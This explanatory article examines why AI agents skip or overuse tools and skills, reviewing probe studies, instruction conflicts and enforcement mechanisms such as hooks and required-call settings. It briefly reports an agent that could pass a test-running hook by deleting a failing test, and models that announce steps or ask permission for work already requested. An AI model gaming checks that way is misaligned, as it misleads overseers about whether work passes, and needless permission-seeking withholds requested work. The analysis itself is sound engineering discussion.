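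Unneeded searches can also make answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the entities very well without searching, but its score fell on 48 of these when it had to search. On the other 350, searching improved 154 descriptions. Chance would produce some of this pattern, since a top score cannot rise. Still, an agent that already has a good answer sometimes does better by not using the tool.

Skipping a tool or skill can be an error even when the model can do the task without it. In the simulated car, the assistant could open the sunroof without checking the weather, but its rules required the check. A skill can also contain information whose absence the model can't detect. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends using skills for opinions and practices particular to a person, team or product. Suppose the body of the header skill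 includes an instruction to store header names in lower case because another program requires it. An agent that skips the skill could write code that passes an obvious test but breaks the other program. Neither the request nor the description mentions the convention, so the owner would need to add it to the description.

Settings outside the prompt can also affect whether a model acts or only answers. Anthropic's models have an effort setting, which trades thoroughness against time and cost. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, at low effort this model is less likely than its predecessor to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends raising the effort setting when Claude skips a file or a test run, and switching to a more capable model only when Claude clearly tried and still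 got it wrong. Rewording a description may therefore not fix a missed trigger that came from the effort setting.

In Su and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 opened skills only slightly more often for tasks it couldn't do alone, which suggests that being able to do a task unaided doesn't explain most missed triggers. Some models instead call tools for almost everything. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of such tasks without tools. A model's ability to answer unaided clearly matters when deciding whether to use a tool or skill, but models often act as if they had misjudged that ability.

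### The need registers but no call follows

A model could misjudge its need for a tool because it has no information about its own limits, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. Researchers have tried to tell these two causes apart by examining the model's internal activity.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a small separate program that tests whether a hidden state contains a particular piece of information. It multiplies each number in the list **h** by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

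*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**h** + *b*))).

Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* to fit labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. If it predicts the labels well, the hidden state contains information that separates the two groups, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* labelled each task by whether the model could solve it without a tool. It then fitted a probe to 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. The probe read the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six Qwen3 and Llama models. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) rebuilt this probe for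 a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reports a score of 0.880, against 0.948 in the original study. Its own probe, which read far fewer numbers, scored 0.934 on the same benchmark.

The probe also predicted when a tool was needed better than the model's own statements did. The researchers used each signal to decide when Qwen3 4B should call a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% when they asked the model whether it could do the task unaided.

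Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to locate where the decision to use a tool goes wrong. They gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools, and it counted as needing the tool for a question if any of the ten answers was wrong. By this definition, Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator for 52% of the problems and Qwen3 8B for 14%.

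The models either skipped a tool they needed or called one they didn't need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The next table shows missed calls as a percentage of the questions that needed a tool and unneeded calls as a percentage of those that didn't, both calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Missed calls, arithmetic | Unneeded calls, arithmetic | Missed calls, TruthfulQA | Unneeded calls, TruthfulQA |
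|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

Many of the missed calls did little harm. The test counts a problem as needing a calculator unless the model solves it ten times in a row, so it would count a problem the model solves 95% of the time as needing one 40% of the time.

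Cheng and colleagues then fitted one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. The call probe worked well almost everywhere, while the need probe worked well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA. For every question put to Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the model's actual need, the need probe's prediction and whether the model called the tool. In the largest group of errors, the need probe's prediction was correct but the model did the opposite. Many of these errors occurred when the probe's prediction was almost certain. They conclude that most failures arise in turning an internal judgement into an action, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

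They also compared the two probes' directions in the model's hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the last layer and last token, where the model produces its next word, the similarity in Llama 3.1 70B was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA. This model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, and the similarity between two random directions in that space typically differs from 0 by about 0.01, so the two signals look almost unrelated.

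These results are weaker evidence that the model "knows" when it needs a tool than the name suggests. Cheng and colleagues fitted the need probe to match the model's actual need, so the two usually agree, and any mismatch between need and action then appears to arise between the probe's reading and the action. A program that had learned only that long sums are hard, without ever seeing the hidden states, might produce similar results. Difficult problems in the arithmetic set often look difficult, with up to 39 numbers in a row. The probe did worse on TruthfulQA, where hard questions look like easy ones. The finding that the need and action directions are unrelated adds little evidence, because calls that don't follow need will naturally have a different internal signature.

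Neither study rules out this alternative. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports a second probe, fitted only to whether a task came from the easy or hard group. At one setting where the two probes led to similar numbers of calls, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the probe fitted to need. Labels specific to the model therefore helped, but difficulty alone accounted for much of the benefit. A probe that stayed accurate among problems of identical form and length would be much better evidence. The interpretation would fail if a classifier given only the question's text did just as well.

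The evidence that the calling signal affects behaviour is firmer. Cheng and colleagues changed the hidden states of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B along the direction of the calling probe, on questions where the model had made the wrong decision. This reversed the decision at least 94% of the time in seven of eight tests, and 66% in the other. They couldn't run a similar test for need, because changing a model's internal signal for need produces no output of its own to check, and they describe that half of their result as correlational.

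They also made the models follow the need probe on questions it hadn't seen, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one otherwise. For Qwen3 8B on arithmetic, the share of mismatched decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Much of that gain doesn't require a probe. This model rarely needed the calculator, so never calling it would have left a mismatch of about 14%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reduced the mismatch from 37.8% to 14.8%, while never calling would have left about 41%. So the hidden states contain useful information about need that the model's choices don't reflect, even if "knowing" is too strong a word for it.

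A model's own judgement is a poor guide to whether it needs a tool. When Cheng and colleagues had the models write yes or no to whether they needed a tool for an arithmetic problem, the later action matched that answer 80% to 98% of the time, but the answers had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with actual need. The hook that Spence used in Claude Code, which made the agent write yes or no for every skill, may work in a similar way, because an agent that has written down a decision is likely to follow it even if the decision is wrong.

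Sometimes the gap between intention and action is visible in the model's output, without any probe. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested models that had to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama 3.1 8B made at most 11 calls on 2,250 tasks under any of five instructions about tool use, and Llama 3.3 70B made none, even though one instruction made tools mandatory. The models wrote that they intended to call a tool without following through with a valid call. Under the default instruction, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger.

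Much stronger models occasionally do something similar. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model can end a turn deep into a long session with a sentence such as "I'll now run X" and no tool call. On long unattended tasks, its successor, Fable 5.1, sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. Anthropic's suggested fix begins by telling the model that the user isn't watching, and Anthropic attributes much of the effect to that sentence. This suggests a different cause from the one in the Llama models. Fable 5.1 may be announcing a plan and waiting for a reply, as people normally do in conversation, even though nobody is there to answer.

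### Instructions that conflict

A trigger phrase is one sentence among hundreds, and some of the others may conflict with it, even if each is clear and sensible by itself. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers sample text for agents that handle money, which forbids Claude to start any payment itself, even one that a person has approved. Some payment tools hold every payment until a person approves it, but the person sees the request only after Claude has called the tool. Anthropic warns that the sample text also forbids that call. The approval request would then never appear.

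Instructions in a prompt can easily conflict because they have several authors. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own staff's Claude Code sessions and found single requests that combined conflicting directions from the system prompt, skills and users, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". According to Anthropic, Claude could generally work out what the user wanted but had to think more carefully to do so.

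Anthropic responded by removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5, Fable 5 and similar models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced an instruction to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line at a time, with an instruction to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code. Where instructions about tools appeared in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions, Anthropic kept only those in the descriptions. It also dropped examples of tool use after finding that they narrowed the range of things the newest models tried.

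The cut is good evidence that these models no longer needed most of the text, but much weaker evidence that conflicting instructions cause missed triggers. Anthropic reduced contradictions, repetition, examples and length all at once, so the result can't show their separate effects. Its evaluations measured coding, and a coding score can stay level while an agent opens fewer skills or more of the wrong ones. If contradictions had been causing many failures, we might also expect scores to rise after the cut, but Anthropic doesn't report a rise.

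Experiments that change one sentence are more informative. The instruction to answer with only an option letter, which almost stopped Qwen 2.5 72B from calling tools, may have created this kind of conflict. The system-prompt line that a user blamed for Claude Code's failure to start sub-agents is another example, if the user is right. Lee and colleagues plan to test discouraging text, which could add to this evidence. If agents clearly open the skill just as often with such text, that would be evidence against conflict as an explanation for missed triggers in that set-up.

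A developer can run a small version of the same test by deleting a line from the project instructions while keeping the request and the skill description the same. If a line such as "keep changes minimal and don't consult extra files" is suppressing the header skill, deleting it should raise the trigger rate. Deleting an unrelated line should have no effect if the agent simply tends to edit the server directly instead of opening the skill.

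### One phrase, different models

A phrase that works on one model can fail or overshoot on the next because it acts on a default that training has already set. A simple formula shows how. It has the same shape as the probe's, but the numbers below are invented for illustration. Let *d* be a model's default inclination to call a tool on a given request, *w* the strength of a phrase and *s* the model's responsiveness to such phrases. The probability of a call is then

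*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* + *sw*))).

Suppose an older model has *d* = −1 on requests that need a certain tool and *d* = −4 on requests that don't. It calls the tool on 27% of the first kind and 2% of the second. A developer adds a forceful phrase with *sw* = 3, which raises the rates to 88% and 27%. The developer accepts some false triggers in exchange for far fewer missed calls. A newer model might start at 88% and 27% without the phrase. If the developer leaves the phrase in, the rates rise to 99% and 88%, so the model calls the tool even on most requests that don't need it.

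Anthropic warns that prompts written for earlier models can make Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overuse tools. Developers had added lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because the earlier models called tools too rarely, but the two newer models respond more strongly to the system prompt. Anthropic recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead. For Opus 4.6, it also advises removing instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", since tools that the earlier models underused will probably trigger appropriately without them.

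Defaults for delegation have changed too. Opus 4.6 has a strong tendency to start sub-agents, and might start one to explore code when a direct text search would be faster. Opus 5 also delegates more readily than its predecessors, according to Anthropic. A sub-agent description that includes "use proactively" to encourage an earlier model could therefore lead either model to delegate work that the main agent could finish in a few steps.

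The pattern seen with Opus 4.6, that newer models need less encouragement, doesn't hold for every tool. Fable 5 rarely calls a tool for sending messages to the user unless the system prompt tells it to, even though the sample tool's description explains when to use it. However, Anthropic also warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work.

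Wording hardly affects some defaults. Claude's current models can think before they reply, and on some models a developer can reduce this by adding a sentence that tells the model to respond directly when in doubt. When Anthropic tested such an instruction on Fable 5.2, the model still thought before replying at medium effort and above, so the company recommends lowering the effort setting instead. In the formula, *s* would be close to 0 for this instruction. Thinking isn't a tool call, but the case shows that a clear instruction can have little effect even on a model that follows most others well.

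Anthropic gives no trigger rates for these claims, and developers usually change the model and other parts of the harness at about the same time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* provides better-controlled evidence from open models, which all attempted the same 2,250 tasks with the same tools. The table compares the default prompt with one that described tools as expensive and told the model to use them sparingly. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

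| Model | Calls by default | Calls when told to be sparing | Change in calls | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2,118 | 484 | −77% | −18.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,211 | 1,020 | −54% | −16.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,404 | 1,912 | −20% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,708 | 2,868 | −23% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,377 | 3,431 | −22% | +1.1 |

The same instruction badly hurt Qwen3 4B but slightly helped the Llama models, which had been making far more calls than there were tasks. Differences in how many calls the models made by default can't fully explain this. The three Qwen3 models made similar numbers of calls by default, yet the instruction removed about three quarters of them in the smallest model and a fifth in the largest, so the models evidently also differed in how strongly they responded to it. A milder version, which told models to use tools only if necessary, had almost no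 effect on Qwen3 14B, which made 2,175 calls instead of 2,211.

The results also show that discouraging calls can remove useful ones, because an instruction to make fewer calls doesn't specify which to drop. When Qwen3 4B was told to make calls sparingly, each call it gave up lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

These differences fit Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that the wordings that reduced tool calls varied between models. If training mattered little, a phrase that worked well on one model would usually have a similar effect on others under the same conditions, and neither set of results shows that. It is harder to establish what in the training is responsible, because the Qwen3 models differ in size as well as training, and the companies behind commercial models publish too little about how they train them.

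Anthropic advises treating a technique that names a particular model as measured on that model, and testing it again before using it on another. The web server owner's skill description can therefore stop working properly even if nobody edits it. An older agent might have opened the header skill only when the description said "CRITICAL: You MUST use this skill for HTTP headers". After an upgrade, the same line could make the agent open the skill when someone only asks what a header is.

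## What makes the link between prompt and action more reliable, and at what cost?

A developer can improve the wording that prompts a model to act, or let a person or software make the decision instead. Destefanis chooses between mechanisms by asking who decides whether each one runs and what it guarantees. By this rule, a step belongs in a skill if it depends on judgement, and in a hook (a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session) if it must happen every time. In Destefanis's view, a common source of unreliable behaviour is a requirement that must always hold but is written as advice.

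The table applies the two questions to the main options.

| Mechanism | Who decides that it runs | Guarantee | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or skill description | The model | None | Whether to act, and how |
| Project instruction file | The harness, in every session | The text is in the context | Whether to follow the text |
| Slash command | The user | The skill's text loads | Whether to follow the text |
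| @-mention | The user | The chosen sub-agent runs | The task message and the work |
| Required-call setting | The developer's program | The model writes a tool call | The arguments, and sometimes the tool |
| Pattern-matched trigger | The harness | The text loads after a matching action | Whether the text is relevant |
| Hook | The harness | A command runs, and may block an action | What to do next |

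### Better wording

Rewording a tool or skill description takes almost no effort and leaves the decision to the model. A good description states in plain language when to use the tool or skill and when not to. Claude Code truncates each skill's catalogue entry at 1,536 characters, so Anthropic advises putting the main use first.

Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction, because Claude can generalise from it. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. If a model overuses a tool, Anthropic suggests replacing the instruction to use it by default with a condition, such as using it when it would improve understanding of the problem. The wording of the request also matters, since Claude will sometimes only suggest changes when asked "can you suggest some changes" but will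 make the edit when told "change this function".

An explicit instruction can make an agent much more likely to use a skill. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, a coding agent had a skill containing documentation for Next.js, the company's framework for building websites. The agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases. When Vercel added a sentence to the project instructions telling the agent to explore the project and then invoke the skill, the trigger rate rose above 95%.

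A more forceful sentence, "You MUST invoke the skill", gave worse results even when the agent opened the skill. The agent read the documentation before looking at the project, and in one test it wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to a configuration file. With the other wording it got both right.

Even a description that passes every test request guarantees nothing, because the model still decides on every run.

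### Putting the information in the context

Vercel then stopped relying on the skill and put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, the project instruction file. The tests covered features of Next.js 16 that were missing from the model's training data. Vercel checked whether the code built, passed an automated style check (linting), and behaved correctly.

| Set-up | Build | Lint | Behaviour | Passed overall |
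|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill and an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All these percentages match whole numbers out of 19, so there were probably only 19 tests. If so, the agent passed nine more tests with the index than with the skill alone, which is a convincing difference, but only four more than with the skill and an instruction. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the behaviour score fell from 63% to 58%, but that would be a difference of one test.

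Vercel attributes the index's success partly to the agent not having to decide whether to look something up. This is only partly right, because the index lists the documentation files without their contents, and the agent still has to open the right one. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model had learned in training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from that of having the file names in view. The skill probably had problems besides missed triggers, since the agent opened it in 44% of cases without any gain in the pass rate.

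A stricter version puts the information itself in the context. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski supplied a tool's report in advance, six models answered nearly every molecule question correctly. This works only if the developer can predict what the model will need. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can similarly load the full text of up to 32 chosen skills when a sub-agent starts.

The main drawback is that the index takes up context space. Vercel compressed its index from about 40 KB to 8 KB without losing the perfect score. At a typical four characters per token, 8 KB is about 2,000 tokens, many times the length of a skill's name and description, and they stay in the agent's context even when the task has nothing to do with Next.js. Vercel still recommends skills for specific jobs that a user starts deliberately, such as upgrading to a new version. Its result comes from one company and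 one framework. mcp.directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills*, which dates Vercel's post to January 2026, notes that an academic study and a test by another company from about the same time reached different conclusions.

Errors also do more damage in text that always loads. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, from the website-building company Wix, compared skills with documentation that Wix had improved for agents. When building extensions, agents completed 85% of tasks with the documentation and 78% with skills. One skill included instructions to build a widget with a library that the project template didn't use. An agent followed them, ran into the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than with the documentation. Accurate skills saved 30% to 50% of the tokens.

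The completion rates are weak evidence because the agents judged their own work. Wix also found that agents with a skill followed it closely and were less likely to look for a simpler solution. This drawback would become more common if skills triggered more often.

### Commands that the user types

A slash command always loads its skill, but the user has to remember to type it. Claude Code's `disable-model-invocation` setting lets only the user load a skill. This keeps the skill's description out of the model's context, which saves space and rules out false triggers, but the model also can't load the skill when it would help. Anthropic recommends the setting for actions such as deploying software, where the user should control the timing.

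A skill can also contain shell commands that the harness runs as the skill loads. Anthropic's example is a skill that summarises uncommitted changes to a project. One line is a command that lists those changes, and the harness replaces it with the command's output before Claude reads the text. The harness is therefore guaranteed to collect the changes once the skill loads, but the quality of the summary depends on the model.

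After a user @-mentions a sub-agent, Claude still writes the task message for it. If the user instead starts the session as the sub-agent, with the `--agent` option, their own words reach it directly. According to Anthropic, the sub-agent's instructions then normally replace Claude Code's system prompt, and the work no longer happens in a separate context. Developers can also prevent false triggers with a rule that denies access to a particular sub-agent.

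### Settings that require a tool call

A developer can require a model to call a tool through a setting that Anthropic's interface names `tool_choice`. With `auto`, the model can call a tool or reply without one. With `any`, it must call one of the available tools, and with `tool`, it must call the one the developer names. The server enforces `any` and `tool` by writing the start of the model's reply, so that the model can only continue with a call. Anthropic warns that the model therefore gives no explanation before the call, even when prompted for one.

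The setting doesn't ensure that the call makes sense. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode for arguments. OpenAI says its version makes them fit the parameter schema if the schema meets certain requirements. Their content can still be wrong. A model that must call a tool also can't ask the user a question instead. The sample tool in OpenAI's *Function calling* returns a horoscope and requires an astrological sign. If the user hasn't mentioned one, a model that must call the tool has to put something in the field.

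Requiring a call can also stop the model from reasoning first and add processing time. Models such as Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 normally think before they reply, but Anthropic notes that they skip this when a call is required. In an agent that makes many queries, the program can't leave the setting on `any`, because the model could never finish with an ordinary answer. Each time the setting changes, the server has to process the conversation's messages again instead of using its cached copy.

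Some of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, don't accept the setting and return an error if a request requires a call. For the last three, Anthropic suggests `auto` with strict arguments and an explicit instruction that names the tool. The model then decides whether to call the tool, and only the form of the arguments is enforced. A harness could still reject a reply that contains no call and ask again, although this fully worked for only one of the three small models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. Using the model's native tool interface may also help, since in their tests it made calls much steadier on some tasks but not on others.

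### Triggers that match the previous action

*RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses software to control when a skill's text enters the context. The system trains a model on tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house, and writes and revises short skills during training. Each skill has one of three kinds of trigger. A general trigger loads the skill at every step, a beginning trigger loads it only at the start of a task, and an action-pattern trigger loads it when the agent's previous action matches a regular expression (a formula for a pattern of text). For example, the pattern `search\[.*\]` matches any search, so a skill about interpreting search results loads immediately after one.

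The software checks the pattern without calling a model, and the same action always gives the same result. The loaded skill includes a note on when to use it, and the model judges whether the note fits the situation. The software guarantees that the advice is present, but the model can still disregard it.

Loading skills selectively saves context. When He and colleagues replaced the conditional triggers with general ones, the context during training grew to 1.29 times its length without skills. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 89.8% of the household tasks with the full system and 75.3% after ordinary training without skills. The system also tested and revised the skills during training, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the triggers.

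Models also applied skills where they didn't fit, and smaller models sometimes wrote a skill's name as if it were an action. Presenting skills as tools would give the model more control over when to use them, but would add a step each time. The system also rejects any new pattern that would have fired in fewer than half of the stored attempts, so this version suits routine situations better than rare emergencies.

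### Tests before every commit

Suppose the owner of the web server wants the agent to run the project's automated tests before every commit, which is a change saved in the version-control program Git. The owner could start by writing "Run the tests before every commit" in the project instructions, which adds only a few tokens to the context in every session. If the agent follows the instruction 95% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of no misses in 20 commits is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

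A skill could hold a fuller procedure, including which tests to run and what to do when one fails. But Claude can commit code without help, so it may never open the skill. If the user types `/commit`, the skill loads, and a command inside it can run the tests automatically and show Claude the results. Claude could still commit after a test fails.

Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains how Claude Code can handle the rule with a hook instead. When the agent calls the shell tool with a command such as `git commit -m "Read headers"`, the harness first looks for hooks registered for `PreToolUse`, the event that occurs before a tool runs. The owner's hook has a matcher that selects the shell tool and a filter for commands that begin with `git commit`, so the harness starts the owner's script and passes it the details of the call. The script runs the tests and reports the result as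 a numeric exit code. If the code is 0, the usual permission rules apply. Code 2 blocks the commit, and Claude receives the script's explanation so that it can fix the problem.

The tests now run whether or not Claude would have chosen to run them, and a hook in the project's settings also covers the sub-agents' tool calls. But it is easy to set up the hook so that failing tests don't block the commit. Many test programs report a failure with exit code 1, and Claude Code normally treats any code other than 0 or 2 as a fault in the hook itself and lets the action proceed. A script that passes on the 1 unchanged would therefore allow the commit. The owner has to convert the 1 to a 2, or set the hook to block whenever it fails.

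A filter that specifies more than the program's name can also be too broad, because it fires on any shell command containing a variable or another command. Printing the date with `echo $(date)` could run the whole test suite unless the script checks the command first. A hook set only on the Bash tool misses commits made through PowerShell or an outside Git tool. Anthropic describes the filter as best-effort and recommends its permission system for rules that must always allow or deny something.

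A hook's reliability also depends on where the owner puts it. If it is in the commit skill's own file, it becomes active only after the skill is invoked, so when the model decides whether to invoke the skill, the hook is no more reliable than the skill. Some hooks call a model to judge the action instead of running a script. The check is then certain to start, but its result depends on the model's judgement.

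Even a well-built hook has drawbacks. If the tests take two minutes, 20 commits add 40 minutes of waiting, and the wait is the same for a commit that only corrects a spelling mistake. The hook would also block a programmer who deliberately commits a failing test before writing the code to make it pass. And because the hook checks only whether the tests pass, an agent could get past it by deleting a failing test instead of repairing the code. Anthropic calls removing or editing tests "unacceptable" in its sample instructions for long projects, but that rule again relies on the model following a written instruction.

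A hook would be much less useful for the header skill. According to Anthropic, command hooks can't make Claude call a tool or start a slash command. They can run a program, block an action or add text for Claude to read. The owner could use one to add a reminder about the header skill to every request, as Spence did with other skills, but that wouldn't guarantee that Claude opens it.

### Payments and deletions

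An occasional missed trigger may be tolerable for a skill, but a single false trigger can be serious if the tool moves money or deletes data. Anthropic warns that its sample text forbidding Claude to send payments "doesn't enforce anything", and advises developers to have a person approve each call to any tool that can move money. An agent that should never send payments can instead have a tool that queues them for a person to release, and no tool that can send them, so it can't send a payment through its tools however it interprets the prompt.

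Anthropic's guide has sample text that tells Claude to ask before deleting files or database tables. A hook can enforce this by intercepting the call and showing the user a permission prompt. It can also deny the call, which generally works even when the user has turned permission prompts off. Both work only if the hook recognises the dangerous call. A script that looks for `rm -rf` would block that command but not every other way of deleting files, so limiting which files the agent's commands can change gives better protection.

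Approval takes a person's time and stops the agent until someone responds. That is reasonable for a bank transfer, but requiring approval for every file the agent reads would make the agent useless. Approval also adds very little safety when the person doesn't check carefully, for example when they approve a transfer without reading the account number.
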